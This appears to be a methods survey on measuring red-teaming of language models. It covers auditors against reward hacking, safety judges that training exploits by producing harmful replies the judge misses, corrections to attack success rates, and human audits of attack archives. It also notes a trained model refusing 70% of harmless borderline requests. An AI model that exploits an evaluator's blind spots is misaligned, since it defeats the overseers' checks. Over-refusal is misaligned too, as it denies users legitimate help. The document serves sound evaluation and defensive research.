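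The frozen auditor was used in new training runs, in which a language model could increase its reward by raising A. These runs were a new search for exploits, but a fairly mild one, since nobody trained a new hacker specifically to evade the finished auditor. Beigi and colleagues argue that an auditor trained against a hacker should withstand the weaker pressure of normal training, and the results support this for the runs they tried.

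None of the three tasks involved harmful content. A red-team search could use this kind of auditor with an open classifier such as Llama Guard, whose activations are available, but not with a judge behind a commercial interface. The auditor would also need varied training, because an archive designed to contain ten attack styles might contain several unrelated kinds of exploit. When Beigi and colleagues trained it on either sycophancy or padding and tested it on the other, it separated genuine responses from exploits fairly well, with an AUROC of at least 0.75. When either the training or the test involved code, the AUROC fell to between 0.55 and 0.62, not far above chance.

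### Testing a judge before using it as a reward

In *Jev-as-a-Reward*, Lee, Moon and colleagues (2026) propose a procedure for deciding whether a safety judge is good enough to train against, but they don't repair the judge. They train target models to be safer by rewarding responses the judge calls safe, so the models can exploit the judge by producing harmful responses that it misses. In red-teaming the exploitable error is the reverse, a safe response judged harmful, but most of the procedure would work for either error.

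The team first sets the judge's question and a confidence threshold, then runs the judge on human-labelled responses to see which way it errs. Next, they train a model against the judge while two other evaluators, which have no influence on the reward, measure the results. Finally, people label a sample of responses from late in training. When the judge's supplier releases a new version, the team repeats the offline tests and runs new training with that version.

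The judge was Jev, the decision model that the Commonwealth Bank's researchers also tested. In the offline test, Jev confidently classified 30 of 267 harmful responses as safe, and it never confidently classified a harmless response as harmful. A search evaluator with similar errors would start with few false successes, at least if it counted only confident verdicts. Lee and colleagues did not train an attacker against Jev, so it is unknown whether false successes would remain rare during a search. Llama Guard 3 also confidently classified 15 of those 30 responses as safe, although only about three would be expected if the two models' errors were independent.

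For the training runs, they track both the amount and the share of missed harm. The amount is the number of harmful responses that the judge confidently passes, divided by all responses to harmful requests. The share is the same number divided by the harmful responses only. Suppose 100 of 1,000 responses are harmful early in training and the judge confidently passes 10 of them, while later 20 of 1,000 are harmful and it passes 6. The share has risen from 10% to 30%, which looks like exploitation, but the amount has fallen from 1% to 0.6%. The share rose because training removed most of the harmful responses that the judge catches.

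This is roughly what happened when the reward was the probability Jev assigned to a response being safe. The amount of missed harm fell in all 11 runs, significantly in seven, while the share usually rose. When Lee and colleagues rounded the same probability to a yes or no, the amount of missed harm rose significantly in both runs, by 1.5 and 1.7 percentage points. The ASR on HarmBench still fell, from 29% to about 16%, so a team that looked only at the benchmark would have missed the problem.

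With the yes-or-no reward, all eight responses to a prompt earned the same reward in 92% of cases, which leaves GRPO no training signal. In the other 8%, rewards differed much more than they did when the reward was a probability. This may explain the result, but the yes-or-no reward was tested on only one target model.

The judge's accuracy was unchanged because nobody retrained it, but a model rewarded only for safety lost to its original version in most comparisons of helpfulness. Adding a reward for helpful answers to ordinary requests fixed this for Llama 3.1 8B but not fully for Qwen2.5-7B. One of the Qwen runs refused 70% of the harmless but borderline requests in one test, up from 18%.

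The human labels also showed that Qwen3Guard, one of the evaluators that measured the results, sometimes overstated harm. Zhang and colleagues had also used this classifier to train their attacker. People labelled a sample of responses that Qwen3Guard had called unsafe or controversial and Jev had confidently called safe, and they judged only 13% harmful. That figure is not Qwen3Guard's overall precision, because the sample contained only responses on which the two evaluators disagreed. The two annotators also often disagreed with each other (kappa = 0.21). Even so, most of the responses in this sample were probably harmless.

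## Estimating the true success rate of an archive

Suppose a red team's search produces an archive of 1,000 prompts, and the HarmBench classifier labels 950 as successful, giving a reported attack success rate (ASR) of 95%. Two standard formulas estimate the true rate from the reported rate and the classifier's error rates, which are measured on human-labelled responses.

### Two corrections that disagree

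The precision correction multiplies the reported rate by the evaluator's precision. Gao recommends it for classifiers that flag too much, and *A Coin Flip for Safety* uses it to compare attacks. The HarmBench classifier had a precision of 83.5% on the responses in Gao's study, so the estimate is

0.95 × 0.835 ≈ 0.79

or 79%. This removes the expected false positives but does not add back any harmful responses that the classifier missed.

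The Rogan-Gladen estimator, which comes from the study of imperfect medical tests, allows for both kinds of error. It uses the evaluator's recall and its specificity, which is the share of harmless responses that the evaluator correctly calls harmless. (Specificity is 1 minus the false-positive rate.) If t is the true success rate, the evaluator should report

reported rate = recall · t + (1 − specificity) · (1 − t)

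and solving for t gives

t = (reported rate + specificity − 1) / (recall + specificity − 1)

The classifier's recall was 0.974, and Gao's figures imply a specificity of about 0.84. The estimate is therefore

(0.95 + 0.84 − 1) / (0.974 + 0.84 − 1) ≈ 0.97

or 97%, which is higher than the reported rate. With these error rates, the classifier overstates the true rate when it is below about 86% and understates it when it is above that.

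The two estimates differ by 18 points because each assumes that a different quantity is the same in the archive as in the labelled set. For the precision correction, that quantity is precision, the share of flagged responses that are harmful. Precision depends on how common harmful responses are. About 45% of Gao's responses were harmful. If only 5% had been, the same classifier would have had a precision of about 24%.

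The Rogan-Gladen estimator allows the share of real successes to change but assumes that recall and specificity stay the same. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) recommends it for this reason. In the paper's simulations, the estimator stayed accurate when the labelled set and the test set had different shares of correct answers, while the other corrections tested became biased.

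Each estimate also contradicts the assumption behind the other. If 79% of the prompts really worked, a classifier with the published recall and specificity would flag only about 80% of the archive, not 95%. If 97% worked, the classifier's precision on the archive would be over 99%, not 83.5%.

### How a search breaks the assumptions

A search can change both the share of real successes and the evaluator's error rates. If the HarmBench classifier guided the search and the archive kept only prompts that the classifier flagged, then the classifier has misjudged every harmless response in the archive, so its specificity there is zero, whatever it was in validation. In the earlier example with 200 candidates per cell, the Rogan-Gladen estimator would turn the reported 95% into an impossible 106%, when the true rate was 29%.

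A held-out evaluator is safer, but its error rates may also change. The Rogan-Gladen estimator divides by recall + specificity − 1, known as Youden's J, which is 1 for a perfect evaluator and 0 for one that guesses. The HarmBench classifier's J was about 0.81 on Gao's responses. When half the responses are harmful, J is twice the accuracy minus 1, so the accuracies of 45% and 58% on the coin-flip audit's preselected responses correspond to J values of −0.10 and 0.16.

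Dividing by a small J magnifies any mistake in the error rates. At a J of 0.81, overestimating the specificity by 2 points changes the estimate by at most about 2.5 points. At a J of 0.16, the same mistake can change it by about 12 points. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) studied what happens when researchers measure a judge's error rates on one model's answers and reuse them for another's. In one simulation, the corrected comparison was further from the truth than the raw one. In a test on biology questions, one judge had a J of 0.09 on answers from Gemma 3 and 0.38 on answers from Qwen 2.5. Reusing error rates in that test could produce a confident conclusion that the worse model was better.

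*Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which two targets both have a true success rate of 50%, and the judge correctly labels 80% of the responses from each. The judge makes more false positives on the first target and more false negatives on the second, so it reports success rates of 60% and 46%. A developer who compares archives from before and after safety training could likewise mistake a change in the judge's errors for a change in the true success rate, since training changes how the target words its answers.

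Lee and colleagues' confidence interval for the Rogan-Gladen estimator accounts for the limited size of both the archive and the labelled set. For the archive of 1,000 prompts, it runs from about 94% to 100%. It is narrow because it covers only sampling error, and the true rate could be far outside it if the search has changed the classifier's error rates. The labels therefore have to come from the archive itself.

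### Auditing the archive

The team could draw 50 of the 950 flagged prompts at random and have people read the responses. Suppose the readers confirm 30 as harmful. The evaluator's precision on this archive is then 60%, with a 95% interval of about 46% to 72%. Multiplying this precision by the reported success rate of 95% gives a confirmed success rate of about 57%, with an interval of 44% to 69%. Both estimates from the published error rates were well above that.

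This method applies the same precision correction but measures precision on the right responses. The sample has to be random because the highest-scoring prompts are the most likely to be overrated. People also need to judge the responses by the criterion the team will report, such as compliance with the request or usable harmful information.

The 57% estimate leaves out any real successes among the 50 prompts that the evaluator did not flag. In this archive, they could add at most 5 points. If the team read 20 of the 50 and found 2 harmful, the estimate would rise by half a point. Unflagged prompts matter much more when the reported rate is low. If an evaluator flags 10% of an archive and 5% of the rest are real successes, the missed successes add 4.5 points.

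A sample of 50 is enough to show that 95% is badly wrong, but not to detect a small difference between two archives. Beyer, Xhonneux and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-Safety Evaluations Lack Robustness*, recommend checking about 100 examples by hand for each new attack or defence. If 60% were confirmed, the interval for precision would be about 50% to 69% with 100 labels and about 53% to 67% with 200. These intervals describe only one archive, and another run of the same search might produce a better or worse archive, so a claim about the method needs audits of several runs.

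Statisticians have also found ways to combine a few human labels with many model verdicts. The method that suits an archive best is probably prediction-powered inference. In the version that Fiedler tested, called PPI++, the estimate is

t = H + λ(E_all − E_sample)

where H is the success rate that people found in the labelled sample, E_sample is the rate that an evaluator reports for the same sample, and E_all is the rate it reports for everything. The weight λ depends on how informative the evaluator is. Suppose a held-out evaluator flags 70% of the 50 labelled responses but only 64% of all 950. The sample was probably a little more harmful than the rest, so with λ at 0.5 the estimate of precision falls from 60% to 57%. If the evaluator is useless, λ should be close to 0, which leaves the human estimate as it was.

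In Fiedler's simulations, PPI++ stayed reliable as the judge got worse, as long as it had labels for each model under comparison. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) proposes combining the two kinds of label by constrained maximum likelihood instead. All of these methods still require labeling a random sample from the archive. The search evaluator's yes-or-no verdict can't help within the flagged prompts, because it is the same for all of them.

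Using a judge may improve the estimate only slightly. Lee and colleagues compared using a fixed number of human labels to measure a judge's error rates for the Rogan-Gladen estimator with using them to estimate the true rate directly. On Chatbot Arena, where people vote on which of two chatbot answers is better, direct labelling was more precise than using any of the seven judges they tested. On an easier benchmark, using a judge could be more precise.

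### Several replies to one prompt

Red-teamers often sample several responses to each prompt and count it as successful if the evaluator flags any of them, as Samvelyan and colleagues did with four in their JailbreakBench test. An evaluator with a specificity of 0.84 wrongly flags 16% of harmless responses. If its errors are independent, the chance that it flags at least one of four is

1 − 0.84⁴ ≈ 0.50

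so half of the prompts that never elicit anything harmful would count as successes. With ten responses, the figure is about 83%. If the evaluator always made the same mistake on all the responses to a prompt, it would stay at 16%. Real errors probably fall in between.

The same problem arises when several prompts count towards one request. In their comparison on benchmark datasets, Dang and colleagues count each original request at most once, however many attack prompts they derive from it. This stops one weak request from adding hundreds of successes, but a single false positive is then enough to count the request as broken. With 20 prompts for a request and a false-positive rate of 5%, the chance of at least one false positive is about 64% if the errors are independent.

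Repeated sampling changes what the success rate means, even when the evaluator is perfect. Chouldechova and colleagues describe a study that reported 89% for an attack called Generation Exploitation, using the best of 392 responses to each request, and 31% for GCG, using a single response. A request that works 1% of the time has about a 98% chance of succeeding at least once in 392 attempts.

They then sent 160 unaltered requests to Llama 2 7B Chat 50 times each, at a setting that makes its output highly random. The attack success rate (ASR) was 83%. An earlier study, which used a different judge and one response per request, had reported 31% for the same requests. An automatic judge counted the successes, so some of the increase may come from false positives. The result still suggests that a new attack should have to beat plain repetition with the same number of attempts.

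Requiring more than one flagged response makes the count stricter. This table assumes the HarmBench classifier's published error rates and independent errors:

| How often the prompt really works | Counted if any of four responses is flagged | Counted if at least two are flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 50% | 12% |
| A quarter of the time | 84% | 46% |
| Always | almost 100% | almost 100% |

The stricter rule removes most of the false successes but also drops about half of the prompts that work a quarter of the time. Those prompts could matter because an attacker can try them again. The rule also does little about an evaluator that misjudges every response to a prompt in the same way. Beyer and colleagues recommend reporting attacks that use many attempts separately from those that use one, and checking the successes of the many-attempt attacks by hand where possible.

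### How often human labellers disagree

An audit can only be as accurate as its labels. In *Separating Prompt Harmfulness from Interaction Safety via Partial Generation* (2026), two people labelled 1,050 prompt-response pairs and agreed on 92.6% of them. But one called 161 responses harmful and the other 103, so the harm rate would be 15% or 10% depending on whose labels we used. The published figures imply that they agreed on only 93 harmful responses, so most of their agreement was on responses they both called safe.

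Annotators disagree more on borderline material. In *BabelSafe* (2026), a multilingual safety benchmark, individual annotators matched the dataset's labels on 88.1% of the original queries but only 72.6% of the responses, which its builders designed to be close to the line between safe and unsafe. *Paved with True Intents* (2026) reports a kappa of 0.55 for prompts that a safety classifier misjudged. An archive probably contains many such cases.

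People also don't always agree with their own earlier labels. In *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (2026), an annotator who relabelled 124 responses after an interval gave the same label to 115 of them (93%). In a sample of 618 cases weighted towards hard ones, the annotator found 494 successful attacks and the automatic grader found 402. Human labels can therefore raise an estimate as well as lower it.

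Labelling errors inflate the estimated success rate most when real successes are rare. Suppose labellers misjudge 10% of harmful responses and 10% of harmless ones. If 60% of the responses are harmful, the labellers will report 58%. If only 5% are harmful, they will report 14%, nearly three times the true rate. An audit of a robust target therefore needs especially careful labelling.

Two people should label the sample independently, without seeing the evaluator's scores, and the team should publish each person's rate as well as the figure they settle on. Gao also tested the labellers by including 12 responses already known to be harmful. One labeller recognised all 12 and the other recognised 11. Including responses known to be harmless would test whether labellers mistake harmless responses for harmful ones, the error that inflates an archive's success rate.

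### Checks on particular errors

A team can also test the evaluator on responses known to be harmless. These should resemble the archive, because plain refusals are too easy to classify. Suppose the team collects 50 harmless responses in the archive's attack styles, including the 1890 clerk's speech against swindlers, and the evaluator flags 20 as harmful. Its false-positive rate on this kind of text would then be about 40%, not the published 16%. For a more demanding test, the team could run the entire search against a stand-in target that can give only harmless answers. Any successes recorded would be false positives, though the evaluator might misclassify a real target's harmless answers at a different rate.

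A held-out evaluator can show whether exploitation grows during the search. The team saves the archive at regular intervals, starting with the initial prompts, and scores each copy with both the search evaluator and the held-out one. As with trained attackers, a growing gap between the two success rates is better evidence of exploitation than a large one. Beyer and colleagues compared the HarmBench classifier with StrongREJECT on more than 5 million responses and found that they differed by up to 25% for particular attacks and 24% for particular target models. A growing gap could also mean that the responses have become harder to judge. Labelling a few dozen responses from an early copy and a late one would help distinguish the two explanations.

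Sending each prompt to the target again identifies successes that depended on one lucky response. *Empirical analysis of PGA-MAP-Elites for Neuroevolution in Uncertain Domains* (2022), a study of quality-diversity search for robot control, measures the loss as the difference between an archive's stored score and its score after re-evaluation, scaled to allow comparison. If an archive's ASR fell from 95% to 76% on fresh responses, it would have lost 20% of its recorded successes. The fresh responses are also better for people to label, because the search did not select them.

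Replaying can also happen during the search. Flageat and Cully describe Adaptive-Sampling, which re-evaluates a cell's occupant whenever a new solution competes for the cell. An attack search could rerun the stored prompt against the target before each comparison, so that a prompt that scored well by chance would eventually be replaced. This would add at least one call to the target per comparison.

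The feature labels also need to be checked. *Don't Bet on Luck Alone* (2023) calls an archive illusory if its solutions may not belong in the cells that hold them. To correct the archive, the program re-evaluates every solution, moves it to the cell that matches its average measured features, and keeps the best solution in each cell. For attack prompts, people could assign a risk category and an attack style to each confirmed success without knowing which cell it came from. Suppose 57 of 100 cells hold a confirmed success, but 12 of those prompts belong in cells that already have one. The archive then has 57 working prompts that cover only 45 combinations of risk and style.
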